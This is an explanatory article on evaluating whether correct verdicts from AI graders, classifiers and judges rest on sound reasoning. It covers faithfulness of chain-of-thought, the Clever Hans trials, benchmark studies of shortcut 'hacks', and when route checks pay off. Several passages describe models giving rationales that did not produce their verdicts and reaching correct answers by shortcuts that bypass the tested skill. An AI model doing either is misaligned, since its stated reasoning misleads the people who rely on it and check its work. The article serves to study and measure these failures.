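# Checking the Reasoning Behind Correct Verdicts in Automated Classification and Grading

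## Correct verdicts and the routes to them

Automated classifiers, graders and judges now handle material that people once had to read. A spam filter labels an email, an essay grader assigns a mark, and an AI judge (a language model that scores or compares outputs) picks the better of two answers. A system's *verdict* is the output being evaluated, which may be a label, a mark, a preference or a final answer. People usually evaluate such a system by running it on cases whose correct verdicts they already know and measuring how often it matches them. This measure, called accuracy, is easy to compute and to compare across systems.

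Accuracy measures whether a system's verdicts are correct, not how the system reached them. The process that led to a verdict is its *route*, whether or not a written record of it exists. A system that guesses, makes two errors that cancel, or relies on something the rules forbid can score as well as one that does the job properly. A *wrong-route verdict* is a correct verdict whose route is invalid or rests on a ground the task does not permit. Anyone who runs an evaluation has to decide whether such verdicts matter for its purpose and, if they do, what evidence beyond the verdict (*route evidence*) would expose them.

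*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a language model for 15% of 80. The model writes that 80 × 0.2 = 12 and answers 12. This is the right answer, since 0.15 × 80 = 12, and it would get full marks against any answer key. Advani faults the model for using 0.2 instead of 0.15, but the model also multiplied wrongly, since 80 × 0.2 is 16. The second error hides the first, because without it the model would have answered 16 and been marked wrong. Anyone who learned the method from this answer and used it to find 15% of 90 would get 18 instead of 13.5.

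### Four combinations of verdict and route

A verdict can be right or wrong, and the route to it can be sound or faulty, which gives four cases. The same arithmetic problem can provide an example of each.

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sound route | Multiplies 80 by 0.15 and answers 12 | Correctly takes 15% of the figure on an invoice, but the invoice has a misprint |
| Faulty route | Multiplies by 0.2, slips, and answers 12 | Multiplies by 0.2 and answers 16 |

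An accuracy score counts correct verdicts, whether or not the reasoning behind them was sound. Suppose two essay graders each give the right mark to 80 essays out of 100. One reached 78 of those marks by applying the rubric. The other reached only 45 that way and based the remaining 35 on the length of the essay. Length here is a *shortcut*, a cue that yields correct verdicts on the test data without the skill being tested. Both graders score 80%, and the difference between them won't affect their scores until they grade a long, bad essay.

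*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a quadratic equation. One solver derives the roots from the formula, another makes a mistake in the derivation and gets the wrong roots, and a third tries numbers until some fit. Answer-only scoring marks the second solver wrong but gives the first and third the same score.

Researchers who study decision-making drew this table well before anyone applied it to language models. Mauboussin, in *More Than You Know*, reproduces a version by Jay Russo and Paul Schoemaker, who named the cells deserved success, bad break, dumb luck and poetic justice. Mauboussin's example of dumb luck is a blackjack player who asks for another card while holding seventeen and draws a four. The statistician Mark Otto, in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026), thinks dumb luck is the most damaging of the four, because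 people are rewarded for it before anyone notices the flaw in the process. Training that scores a model only on its final answers likewise reinforces the lucky 12 exactly as much as the one reached by sound reasoning.

The analogy with gambling is imperfect. In cards, chance comes between a good decision and its result, so good decisions often turn out badly, but a valid calculation from true premises cannot produce a wrong answer. In grading and classification, cases therefore land in the top right cell because an input was misprinted, the evidence pointed the wrong way, or the answer key itself was wrong. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, cite audits that traced shifts in benchmark scores to ambiguous questions and mislabelled answers. Some verdicts that an answer key counts as wrong are right, and checking the reasoning behind them is one way to find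 them.

### How a language model writes its reasoning

Many language models now write out reasoning before they answer. How accurately that text records the route to the answer depends on how the model produces the text.

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Each new token joins the input before the model generates the next, as *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) explains. A reasoning model first writes a *trace*, the working that precedes the answer, and *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) notes that special tags fence this text off from the final answer. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the sequence: the model samples the trace until it produces a token that ends the thinking, then samples the answer with both the question and the trace as input. If $q$ is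 the question, $r$ the trace and $a$ the answer, the probability of the whole output is

$$p(r, a \mid q) = \prod_t p(r_t \mid q, r_{<t}) \; \prod_t p(a_t \mid q, r, a_{<t}).$$

The first product is the writing of the trace and the second is the writing of the answer.

Nwadike and colleagues point out that one pass through the network performs a fixed amount of computation, so it cannot by itself carry out a search whose length depends on the problem. A model that writes down a partial result can continue from it on the next pass, for as many steps as the problem needs. The trace can then be part of the computation, like the figures someone writes down when doing a sum on paper.

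But the formula guarantees only that the trace is *available* when the model writes the answer. The question $q$ is also available, in every factor of the second product, and nothing forces the answer to depend on $r$. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) observes that later computation may make no use of the trace. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where the model's answer is settled before the trace begins. The 15% sum may be one of these, but the trace fits two explanations. The model may have had 12 from the start because it had met the sum many times in training, in which case the line about 0.2 played no part in the answer. Or it may have tried to calculate and made two mistakes.

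A model often writes its *rationale*, a short statement of reasons offered for a verdict, after giving the verdict. The words of such a rationale cannot have helped produce the verdict. They may still correctly describe how the model reached it, but showing that they do requires separate evidence.

### Valid, faithful, permitted

People who ask whether a system "reasoned correctly" may mean any of three questions, and the answers can differ for the same verdict.

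Stated reasoning is *valid* if its steps support the verdict. Nwadike and colleagues require each step to be correct under the rules of the domain, and the steps to be consistent with one another and with the conclusion, whoever or whatever produced them.

Is it *faithful*? Stated reasons are faithful if they are the ones that in fact produced the verdict.

Does the verdict rest on *permitted grounds*, the considerations that the task, the rubric or the law allows it to rest on?

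Three invented cases pull these apart.

- A grader settles on 7 out of 10 because the essay is long. It then writes a careful argument from the rubric for a mark of 7, and every step of the argument holds. The reasoning is valid and it is unfaithful.
- A shop's software has to say whether a customer's total discount exceeds 25%. The customer gets 20% off and then a further 10% off the reduced price. The program adds the two, gets 30%, reports exactly that, and says yes. The true discount is 28%, so the verdict is right. The reasoning is faithful and uses only the prices it was supposed to use, and it is invalid.
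- A lender bars age from its credit decisions. Its classifier notes that applicants over sixty seldom default, that this applicant is sixty-four, and approves the loan, giving that as its reason. Suppose the statistic is true and the approval correct. The reasoning is valid and faithful, and its ground is not permitted.

The essay grader also shows why the three questions need different evidence. A reader can judge validity from the text alone. Faithfulness is a relation between the text and the computation behind it, so reading the text can't establish it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that a trace can be fluent and consistent while having no causal connection to the answer. The question about grounds concerns what the verdict was actually based on. The grader's argument cites only the rubric, but the mark came from the essay's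 length, so an auditor who checks only the cited reasons for forbidden grounds will pass the grader.

A correct verdict also does not establish that the stated reasons are faithful. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for faithfulness, finds that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. A model can follow its stated reasoning to a wrong answer, or silently depart from it and reach a right one. Sometimes a user would want the model to depart from its stated reasoning. If an experimenter plants a mistake in that reasoning and the model still answers correctly, the user gets a good answer, but the stated reasoning no longer explains it.

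Permission is the most disputable of the three because it depends on what the task is for. Ren and colleagues treat a correct solution as a "hack" if, at an essential step, it substitutes a strategy that experts in the field would not accept as exercising the skill the problem is meant to test. A numerical computation is therefore acceptable when it confirms a derived result but not when it replaces the derivation. In one of their cases, the task was to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby for primality, and multiplied candidates together until a set matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because, they argue, a local search replaced the intended number theory and showed only that the candidate matched the product. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a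 match on the product is conclusive and the reasoning is valid. Their objection amounts to saying that the problem was meant to test something else, and a solver who was not told this could fairly complain.

### Clever Hans

An investigator can test how a system reaches its verdicts even if it gives no reasons, or gives reasons that nobody trusts. The best-known demonstration of this involved a horse.

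In 1904 a horse named Hans was drawing crowds in a Berlin courtyard. His owner, the former mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, had spent four years teaching him arithmetic, reading, the calendar and music, and Hans tapped out his answers with a hoof. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made fraud look unlikely. That September thirteen men, including a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, came to look for tricks. Different men watched von Osten's head, right hand and other parts of his body, and they saw no signal. Their report ruled out deliberate tricks and unintentional signs of any familiar kind. Many people concluded that Hans could think, although the report had not claimed this.

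In his book *Clever Hans*, Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst describes how he then ran trials in which nobody present knew the answer. An experimenter held up a card so that only the horse could see the number on it. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 such trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number. Next, two men each whispered a number in Hans's ear and asked for the sum, so that only Hans could have known it. He got 3 out of 31 right, and 29 out of 31 when the men repeated the tests with the answers known.

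The design works because both explanations predict correct answers in ordinary exhibitions but predict different results when the questioner doesn't know the answer. A horse that calculates would still answer correctly, while one that relies on the questioner's cues would not.

These trials established that Hans depended on somebody, but not how. Tests with large blinders pointed to sight. He answered correctly in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and 6% when he certainly could not. With an earlier, smaller pair, it was unclear in 39 of 108 trials whether he could see the questioner. Von Osten counted those as trials in which he could not, so the imperfect control made Hans appear to be right about half the time with his view blocked.

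Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. When a questioner bent slightly forward to watch the hoof, Hans began to tap. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signal deliberately. He asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14.

Von Osten's explanation was that Hans could hear questions spoken only inwardly, and he had run trials that seemed to prove it. But Pfungst got correct answers without even asking the question in his head. Stumpf thought von Osten was probably not a fraud, so the person who knew the horse best seems to have given a sincere but false explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) compare the explanations that language models produce to people's reports about their own minds,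 which psychologists have found can differ from the process that actually governs behaviour. They judge such explanations against the standard of intervention. In their example, which does not rely on anything the model wrote about itself, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressed an internal feature associated with Texas and substituted one for California. The model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

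### Four kinds of route evidence

Evaluators can ask for, or collect, four kinds of evidence about a route.

- A *certificate* is data supplied with an output that lets a simple, trusted program confirm a stated property of it, as a list of prime factors lets a program confirm a factorisation by multiplying them.
- Marked steps are the individual lines of a trace or worked solution, each with a judgement on whether it is correct.
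- Tested reasons are stated reasons that an experimenter has altered or contradicted in order to find out whether the verdict depends on them.
- Behaviour on altered inputs is what Pfungst collected: the changes in the verdict, or the lack of them, when an experimenter changes one feature of the case and holds the rest fixed.

The four checks reveal different things about the model's answer to 15% of 80. A marker who reads the steps finds the problem at once, since both lines are wrong. An experimenter could test whether the answer of 12 depended on the line about 0.2 by changing that figure to 0.5 and letting the model finish from there. If it still answers 12, the answer didn't depend on that line. Asking for 15% of 90, of 140 and of 260 would test whether the model can calculate percentages, and would work just as well on a model that wrote no steps. A certificate would add little here,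 because a calculator can already confirm that 12 is correct, however the model reached it.

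## How often correct verdicts rest on faulty reasoning

Published estimates of the share of correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning range from under 4% to over 90%. Differences in systems and tasks explain some of that range, but much of it comes from what the investigators counted as faulty. Some counted any slip in the working, while others counted gaps in a proof, guesses in place of a derivation, or an average score below a cut-off. All of them judged the written working, so the rates don't measure how often models used the reasoning they wrote down.

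*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* tested a model on puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples, and reports a mismatch between answer and reasoning in 38% of 480 attempts. That figure includes both right answers with flawed reasoning and wrong answers with sound reasoning, so it does not estimate the share of correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning.

### Errors in the written steps

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published an early count by human experts in *ProcessBench*. They collected solutions from twelve open Qwen and Llama models to problems from four public sets of mathematics questions. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest step in each solution that contained an error, counting wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing justifications as errors. Up to five annotators read each solution, and the team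 discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. The table gives the results for solutions whose final answer was correct.

| Problem set | Correct answers examined | Share with an erroneous step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 500 | 51.8% |

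No model was much worse than the others, and the share of correct verdicts that rested on faulty reasoning rose with difficulty for all of them. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. They also depend on a strict definition of faulty reasoning, which counts an omitted justification as much as a false formula.

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, set an even stricter standard. They gave 29 models 200 new Olympiad-level problems, each asking for either the best constant in an inequality or the correct relation between two expressions. One AI judge checked the final answer. Four others each checked for one kind of fault: generalising from a few numerical examples, skipping a step, approximating where the proof needed an exact value, or calculating wrongly. A solution passed only if all five judges accepted it.

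Grok 3 mini answered 71.5% of the problems correctly, but only 6.0% of its solutions also passed every step judge. About 92% of its correct answers therefore came from solutions that failed at least one judge. OpenAI's o3 answered about half as many problems correctly (37.0%), but 21.0% of its solutions passed, more than three times Grok 3 mini's share.

The instructions asked the models for rigorous steps, so it was fair to penalise a skipped step, though someone who only needs the constant may not care about the omission. The judges also made mistakes. The one that checked calculations agreed with human labels only 71% of the time on the development problems, and a sound solution had to pass every judge.

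Both counts treat a solution as faulty if it contains a single error. That makes sense for a short solution, but less for the long traces of current reasoning models, which contain false starts and corrections. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used AI annotators to map which steps drew on which earlier ones in 1,260 traces. In the reasoning models' traces, most erroneous steps played no part in deriving the final answer. The models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace, and their corrections were more likely to contribute to a correct answer than the statements they replaced. Counting a trace as faulty because of any error would therefore misclassify many soundly derived answers as wrong-route verdicts.

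### Shortcuts in place of a derivation

Ren and colleagues count hacks instead, the correct solutions in which a shortcut replaces the skill that the problem was meant to test. Such a solution can be free of errors. The researchers identify hacks through three tests:

- The shortcut must replace an essential step. Guessing an incidental value along the way is not enough.
- It must bypass the capability. A valid method that differs from the reference solution is not a hack.
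- The reasoning must fail to establish the answer independently, showing only that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

In one of the audit's chemistry cases, a model had to identify a thallium salt. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that the compound was 81% metal by mass, as stated in the problem, and stopped. It never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. In a similar problem that the audit passed, a model derived an equation from the data, tried iron, and used the same equation to exclude other metals.

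The definition makes no sense for questions meant to be answered from recall. An early version of the audit flagged 75.5% of answers to general-knowledge questions, and Ren and colleagues advise against using the audit on such questions.

For the main measurement, the researchers collected 3,528 solutions from eleven models. The problems covered mathematics, physics and chemistry, and came from contests and from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions written by experts. Experts with PhDs in the relevant field labelled a separate sample of 300 solutions as hacked or clean, without seeing an AI auditor's conclusions. They labelled 35.2% as hacked. The researchers had deliberately included many solutions that the auditor had flagged, so this percentage does not estimate how common hacks are overall. They used the experts' labels to calibrate a panel of three AI judges, which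 then audited the full collection.

To correct a model's score, let $C_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is correct and $H_i$ be 1 if the solution is a hack. *Derivation-adjusted accuracy* (DAA) gives credit only to solutions that are correct and not hacked:

$$\text{DAA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i(1-H_i) = \text{accuracy} \times (1-h),$$

where $h$ is the share of correct answers that are hacks. Across the eleven models, $h$ ran from 8.2% to 44.1%. Six of them show how the correction works.

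| Model | Accuracy | Hacks among correct answers | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The correction moves GPT-5.5 from first of the eleven models to third, and Gemini from fifth to second. But Gemini had an advantage because it was one of the three judges and no model judged its own work. A hack by Gemini counted only if both other judges flagged it, while two votes out of three were enough for a model outside the panel. Among models judged by all three, Kimi-K3 had the lowest rate, at 11.0%.

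Hacking also rose with difficulty, from 2.2% of solutions on easy textbook problems to 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. These ratios cover all solutions, right or wrong, although the definition mentions only correct ones. They are therefore not comparable with the shares that Zheng and colleagues report. Only strong models were given the easy problems, but the rise was still large, though smaller, when Ren and colleagues kept only the strongest current version in each model family: 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. They call their ratios lower bounds because the panel missed more hacks than it wrongly flagged, but where hacks are rare, it could wrongly flag more than it misses.

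Checking for errors flags a different set of solutions than checking for shortcuts. Ren and colleagues ran a step-by-step error checker on 226 solutions with correct answers. It flagged local errors in 53.0% of the solutions without shortcuts and passed 14.7% of those with shortcuts.

### Two rates for the same problems

Of the studies of small models, Advani reports the highest rates of flawed reasoning behind correct answers. Advani tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on school mathematics, science questions and questions that require combining several facts. The reasoning was flawed in 50.2% of correct answers from Mistral-7B, 55.2% from Llama-3-8B and 69.3% from Qwen-2.5-7B.

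The mathematics questions came from GSM8K, where human experts found errors behind only 3.5% of correct answers. Advani's average on the same set is 55.4%. The experts also read solutions by open Qwen and Llama models, including at least one with 7 billion parameters, so the scoring is a likelier explanation for the more than tenfold gap than the models are.

AI judges gave each step a score of 1, 0.5 or 0, and Advani classified a solution as flawed if its average fell below 0.8. This rule makes the classification depend on the solution's length as well as the seriousness of the fault. A two-step solution with one half-credit step scores 0.75 and fails, while a five-step solution with one completely wrong step scores exactly 0.8 and passes, even if the answer depends on that step.

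The judges are a second weakness. The reported kappa of 0.657 on 500 steps measures how well three AI judges agreed with one another, not with people. The paper's appendix also names different judges from the main text and gives them a different question, whether the supplied context fully supports the step. A true statement drawn from general knowledge could fail that test. Advani's figures show that AI judges often mark down small models' reasoning, but they don't establish that half of those models' correct answers rest on bad reasoning.

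### Faults that automatic checks miss

Automatic checks can also undercount. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) uses 150 templates to generate engineering problems with full worked solutions, so every intermediate value is known. One of its checks recalculates only the arithmetic that a model displays. Depending on the model, this check flagged at least one calculation in 0.6% to 23.2% of correct answers. A human expert confirmed 171 of the 189 flags they reached a decision on. The model with the highest rate also displayed the most arithmetic, about ten checkable calculations per response compared with three to six for the others, so it had more chances to make an error.

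Engineers read 300 responses from five other models and labelled every step to see what the checks missed. They found 178 incorrect steps in responses with correct answers. The arithmetic check and an AI judge of individual steps together caught only 36% of such steps.

Of these 178 faults, 175 were minor calculation slips, none of which had prevented a correct answer. Someone who wants to know whether a model understands fluid flow may reasonably ignore a wrong last digit, unless they also plan to reuse the intermediate values.

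Misstated principles are more worrying and harder to detect. The natural sample contained almost none behind correct answers, so Gull and colleagues planted 60 in clean solutions without changing any digits. One defined the hydraulic radius of a channel as perimeter divided by area, instead of area divided by perimeter, but the numbers still followed the correct rule. The checks that work by calculation caught none of the 60, and each of four AI judges caught about a third at most. Finding few errors with a numerical check is therefore poor evidence that the stated principles are right, though planted errors can't show how often models make such mistakes unprompted.

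### How many correct verdicts guessing would produce

The form of the answer also affects how often bad reasoning gets through. Suppose a system solves a share $s$ of its cases soundly and guesses the rest among $m$ equally likely options. It guesses on $1-s$ of the cases and gets one in $m$ of those right, so lucky guesses make up $(1-s)/m$ of all cases. Its accuracy is $s+(1-s)/m$, and the share of its correct verdicts that are guesses is

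$$\frac{(1-s)/m}{s+(1-s)/m}.$$

| Share solved soundly | 2 options | 4 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 25.0% | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 3.8% |

If a system solves 60% of its cases soundly and guesses at random on the rest, lucky guesses make up a quarter of its correct verdicts on yes-or-no questions, but under 1% when there are a hundred possible answers. This proportion rises as the system solves fewer cases soundly, which is one reason to expect correct verdicts to rest on faulty reasoning more often on hard problems.

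When a classifier chooses between two options, its accuracy score is enough to estimate how many of its correct verdicts were lucky guesses. If every wrong verdict came from a guess, there should be as many lucky guesses as wrong verdicts, because a guess between two options is right half the time. A classifier with 80% accuracy would then get 20% of its verdicts wrong and another 20% right by luck, which is a quarter of its correct verdicts.

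The formula assumes blind guessing, but many shortcuts do much better. A model that can test candidates against the question may find the answer among millions of possibilities, as in the search for six consecutive primes. Replacing $1/m$ with $g$, the probability that an unsound route ends in the right answer, accounts for this. The figures from Ren and colleagues imply that $g$ was about 43% for Claude Opus 4.7's shortcuts on open-ended questions, slightly higher than the accuracy of its clean solutions. GPT-4.1 took shortcuts often, but its $g$ was only 7%.

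Answers that are hard both to guess and to check protect a test. Ren and colleagues found the lowest hack ratio of any benchmark, 16%, on a very hard set of physics problems, compared with 42% on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They suggest that whole numbers and names of compounds are easier to search for than formulas, but they did not test this in a controlled experiment.

### Mathematics and pairwise judging

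*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models' correct answers came with faulty reasoning, both on a task with many possible answers and on one with only two. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. On HelpSteer3, where a model reads two responses to a request, writes a critique and picks the better response, flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of the correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.2% of those by a 7-billion-parameter judge.

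In one example, a model had to choose between two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. It picked the right one for its clear structure and called both accounts factually correct. A human reviewer had preferred the same account because the other contained historical errors.

Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the number of possible answers, and the guessing formula gives this explanation some support. On the pairwise task, the three judges had accuracies of about 82%, 80% and 65%. If they had guessed whenever they lacked a sound reason, lucky guesses would have made up about 22%, 24% and 54% of their correct choices. The measured rates are in the same order and roughly similar in size. This doesn't show that the judges were guessing, since a preference for longer or tidier responses could produce much the same numbers.

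Wang and colleagues scored a critique by how closely its main points matched those of a human critique, so a judge who gave a good reason that the human had not mentioned would count as "flawed". They checked this scoring method against human labels on only 49 examples.

Correct yes-or-no verdicts can rest on sound reasoning, especially when accuracy is high. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot falsified definitions. GPT-5.2 spotted 96.1% of them with its reasoning mode on and 96.2% with it off. Its explanations were almost always correct with the mode on, but some were wrong with it off, even though accuracy was nearly the same.

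Wang and colleagues found almost no faulty reasoning behind correct answers on MATH-500, whereas experts in the study by Zheng and colleagues found errors behind 18.8% of correct answers on MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes. Zheng and colleagues used 2024 models and had people search every step for the first error, while Wang and colleagues used mostly newer models and had a single AI judge compare each solution with a reference. Either difference could have lowered the rate Wang and colleagues found, but no experiment has separated their effects.

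The conflict with Ren and colleagues is easier to resolve. MATH-500 is now easy for strong models, which have little need for shortcuts on problems they can solve. Ren and colleagues flagged only 0.5% of the mathematics solutions in their easy tier, which drew its mathematics partly from the simplest MATH-500 problems. Their high rates come from problems that models often cannot solve properly but can sometimes answer by recalling or searching for a candidate and checking that it fits. A large answer space makes blind guessing nearly useless but does little to stop a model that can test its guesses. It also does not help detect a slip that leaves the final answer unchanged.

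## Deciding whether the output alone is enough

A correct verdict reached through faulty reasoning does no harm to someone who needs only that verdict. It does harm when people infer more from it, such as how the system will do on the next case or whether it treated an applicant lawfully. Whether people need evidence of the reasoning depends on how they will use the verdicts.

Checking the output alone is usually enough if all of these conditions hold:

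- A cheap check settles whether the answer is right. Anyone can multiply proposed factors together, and a short program can look for clashes in a timetable.
- The system will face the same sort of cases in use as in the test, so a shortcut that worked in the test will go on working.
- Nobody will treat the score as proof of a skill.
- Nobody has a right to know the reasons for a verdict.

Changing conditions matter less if it is practical to check every verdict once the system is in use. For example, a scheduling program that stops working will produce timetables with clashes, and the check will catch them.

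Each of the following is a reason to ask for route evidence:

- There are few possible answers, so guesses are often right.
- Conditions will change. The essay grader that relied on length for 35 of its 80 correct marks could lose all 35 once students learn to pad their essays.
- Outcomes arrive late or never. A lender that turns someone down doesn't find out whether that person would have repaid.
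- People will read the score as proof of a skill.
- The task forbids certain grounds. A run of correct approvals doesn't reveal whether a lender's classifier used the applicants' ages.
- Someone is entitled to contest the verdict, and can't do so without knowing what it rested on.

One of these reasons may not be enough by itself to justify checking the reasoning. A spam filter has only two possible answers, but users see its mistakes the same day and can report them, so its owner can judge it by outcomes alone, at least until spammers change their tactics. A classifier that predicts which patients will relapse within ten years also has two possible answers, but its owner would wait a decade for the same feedback.

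### Six consecutive primes

A model found six consecutive primes by searching near the sixth root of their product, a solution that Ren and colleagues class as a hack. Its correct answer was enough for one purpose but not for another. The model searched only the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200. Roughly one in twelve whole numbers around 200,000 is prime, so that range should contain only about six primes, which leaves very few runs of six to multiply.

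Checking the answer is easy too. The checker multiplies the six numbers together and confirms that each is prime and that no other primes lie between them. Testing whether a number of this size is prime takes at most 86 divisions, one for each prime up to its square root. Since prime factorisation is unique, someone who wanted the factors now has them with as much certainty as any derivation could give.

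Ren and colleagues accept solutions that test candidates if testing is an accepted method for the problem and the check is conclusive, as when a student tries possible roots of an equation. In the primes example, only the choice of method is in dispute.

In another of their cases, the model's check was inconclusive. The model had to find a formula for a sequence that began 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9. It guessed that the terms were multiples of the golden ratio, about 1.618, rounded down, and checked that this fitted. But multiples of 1.6, rounded down, give the same first twelve terms. The two formulas first differ at the thirteenth, which is 21 for the golden ratio and 20 for 1.6. Because the terms the model checked also fit other formulas, a user without an answer key needs a derivation just to trust the guess, even if it is right.

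Someone who only wants to use the six primes needs no derivation, but a claim about the model's skill may require more evidence than the answer. The solution shows that the model can estimate a root and recognise primes. Its method works because consecutive primes lie so close to the root, and it would fail on a product of six large primes scattered far apart. A benchmark compiler who reports the answer as evidence of skill in number theory is making a claim about problems of that kind too, and so needs evidence of how the model found the primes. Alternatively, the compiler could set a problem that a local search can't solve.

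### Evidence about how people answer tests

Educational testers have long had to justify reading a score as evidence of a skill. Their main reference in the United States is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education have published together since 1966. Testers use "validity" to mean the support for a particular interpretation and use of test scores, not the validity of reasoning. The 2014 edition lists five sources of this support: the test's content, the processes people use to respond to it, its internal structure, how its scores relate to other variables, and the consequences of using it.

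Evidence about response processes is the counterpart of route evidence. *Gathering Response Process Data for a Problem Solving Measure* defines a response process as the cognitive activities that test-takers use to think about and answer the questions. One way to study these is to have people think aloud as they work. Ketterlin-Geller, Haider and McMurrer describe think-aloud interviews for a kindergarten test of numeric relational reasoning, the ability to see how quantities relate. Suppose such a test asks whether 3 + 5 is the same as 5 + 3. One child adds up both sides, and another sees at once that the order makes no difference. Both say yes, but only the second has used the skill the test is meant to measure. The tester can't see this difference in their answers but might hear it if they think aloud.

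Testers don't demand this evidence every time. *Gathering Response Process Data* notes that a test need not have evidence from all five sources, although claims should stay within the evidence and more sources allow a stronger argument. A test of typing speed, for example, needs little inquiry into how people find the keys. The evidence needed depends on the claim, so a new claim may need a new justification. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003), which covers an earlier edition, states that anyone who puts a test to a new use must justify it, with new evidence if necessary. By the same principle, a company that picks a model for its score on contest problems and then has it tutor children would need new evidence, since a tutor has to explain a method as well as reach the answer.

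The testing literature offers a principle more than a settled procedure. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, note that the idea of using response processes as validity evidence goes back to the origins of validity theory, but that the *Standards* first named them explicitly as a source of evidence in what was then the latest edition. Zumbo, Maddox and Care find that researchers don't agree even on what response-process data are.

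Studies of AI graders can borrow the framework and still leave this part out. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three models each score 996 short answers to science questions three times. The models were consistent from run to run. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, GPT scored the correct one higher about 91% of the time. The models also beat baselines based on answer length and overlap with the reference answer, which is some evidence that they weren't relying on those cues alone. But none of these measurements establishes how the models arrived at their scores. Zhao and Li recommend using the method to support human markers, not replace them, and the evidence may be enough for that use.

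### Weighing a check against its errors

Checks on the route make mistakes of their own. A check that misses most faulty routes, or rejects many sound ones, can do more harm than the faults it was meant to catch. A simple calculation of expected costs shows when a check is worth running on a correct verdict. It needs six quantities:

- $r$, the share of correct verdicts that have a faulty route
- $d$, the detection rate, or share of faulty routes that the check flags
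- $f$, the false alarm rate, or share of sound routes that the check flags by mistake
- $L$, the loss from letting a wrong-route verdict pass
- $K$, the loss from rejecting a sound verdict
- $c$, the cost of running the check once

The chance that a verdict has a faulty route and the check flags it is $r \cdot d$, and each such flag prevents a loss of $L$. The chance that the route is sound and the check flags it anyway is $(1-r) \cdot f$, and each of those flags costs $K$. The evaluator also pays $c$ every time. So the check is worth running when

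$$r \cdot d \cdot L > c + (1-r) \cdot f \cdot K.$$

If $L$ is zero, as for the person who only wanted the prime factors, no check on the route is worth paying for.

Compared with the experts' labels, the panel of three AI judges that Ren and colleagues used caught 61% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. The table applies these realistic error rates to 1,000 correct verdicts and leaves out the cost of the check. The last column gives the point at which checking becomes worthwhile.

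| Share with a faulty route ($r$) | Faulty routes caught | Sound routes flagged | Checking pays if $L$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 of 10 | 168 of 990 | 27.6 $K$ |
| 5% | 31 of 50 | 162 of 950 | 5.3 $K$ |
| 21% | 128 of 210 | 134 of 790 | 1.0 $K$ |
| 44% | 268 of 440 | 95 of 560 | 0.4 $K$ |

The panel flagged 21% of GPT-5.5's correct answers. If that is the share with faulty reasoning, checking is worthwhile once a missed fault does slightly more harm than a false alarm. If the share is 5%, about five out of six flags are false, so a missed fault has to do over five times as much harm as a false alarm. The same check can therefore be worthwhile for a weak system on hard problems but not for a strong system on easy ones.

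$K$ depends on what the evaluator does with a flagged verdict. Throwing out a sound exam mark could lose a student a university place, while sending it to a second marker incurs a fee. Suppose the fee is £4, the check costs 20p, and 5% of correct marks were reached by a faulty route. The check then costs about 85p per mark (£0.20 + 0.95 × 0.17 × £4). It catches a faulty route in about 3% of marks (0.05 × 0.61), so to break even, each catch must save about £28 after paying the second marker.

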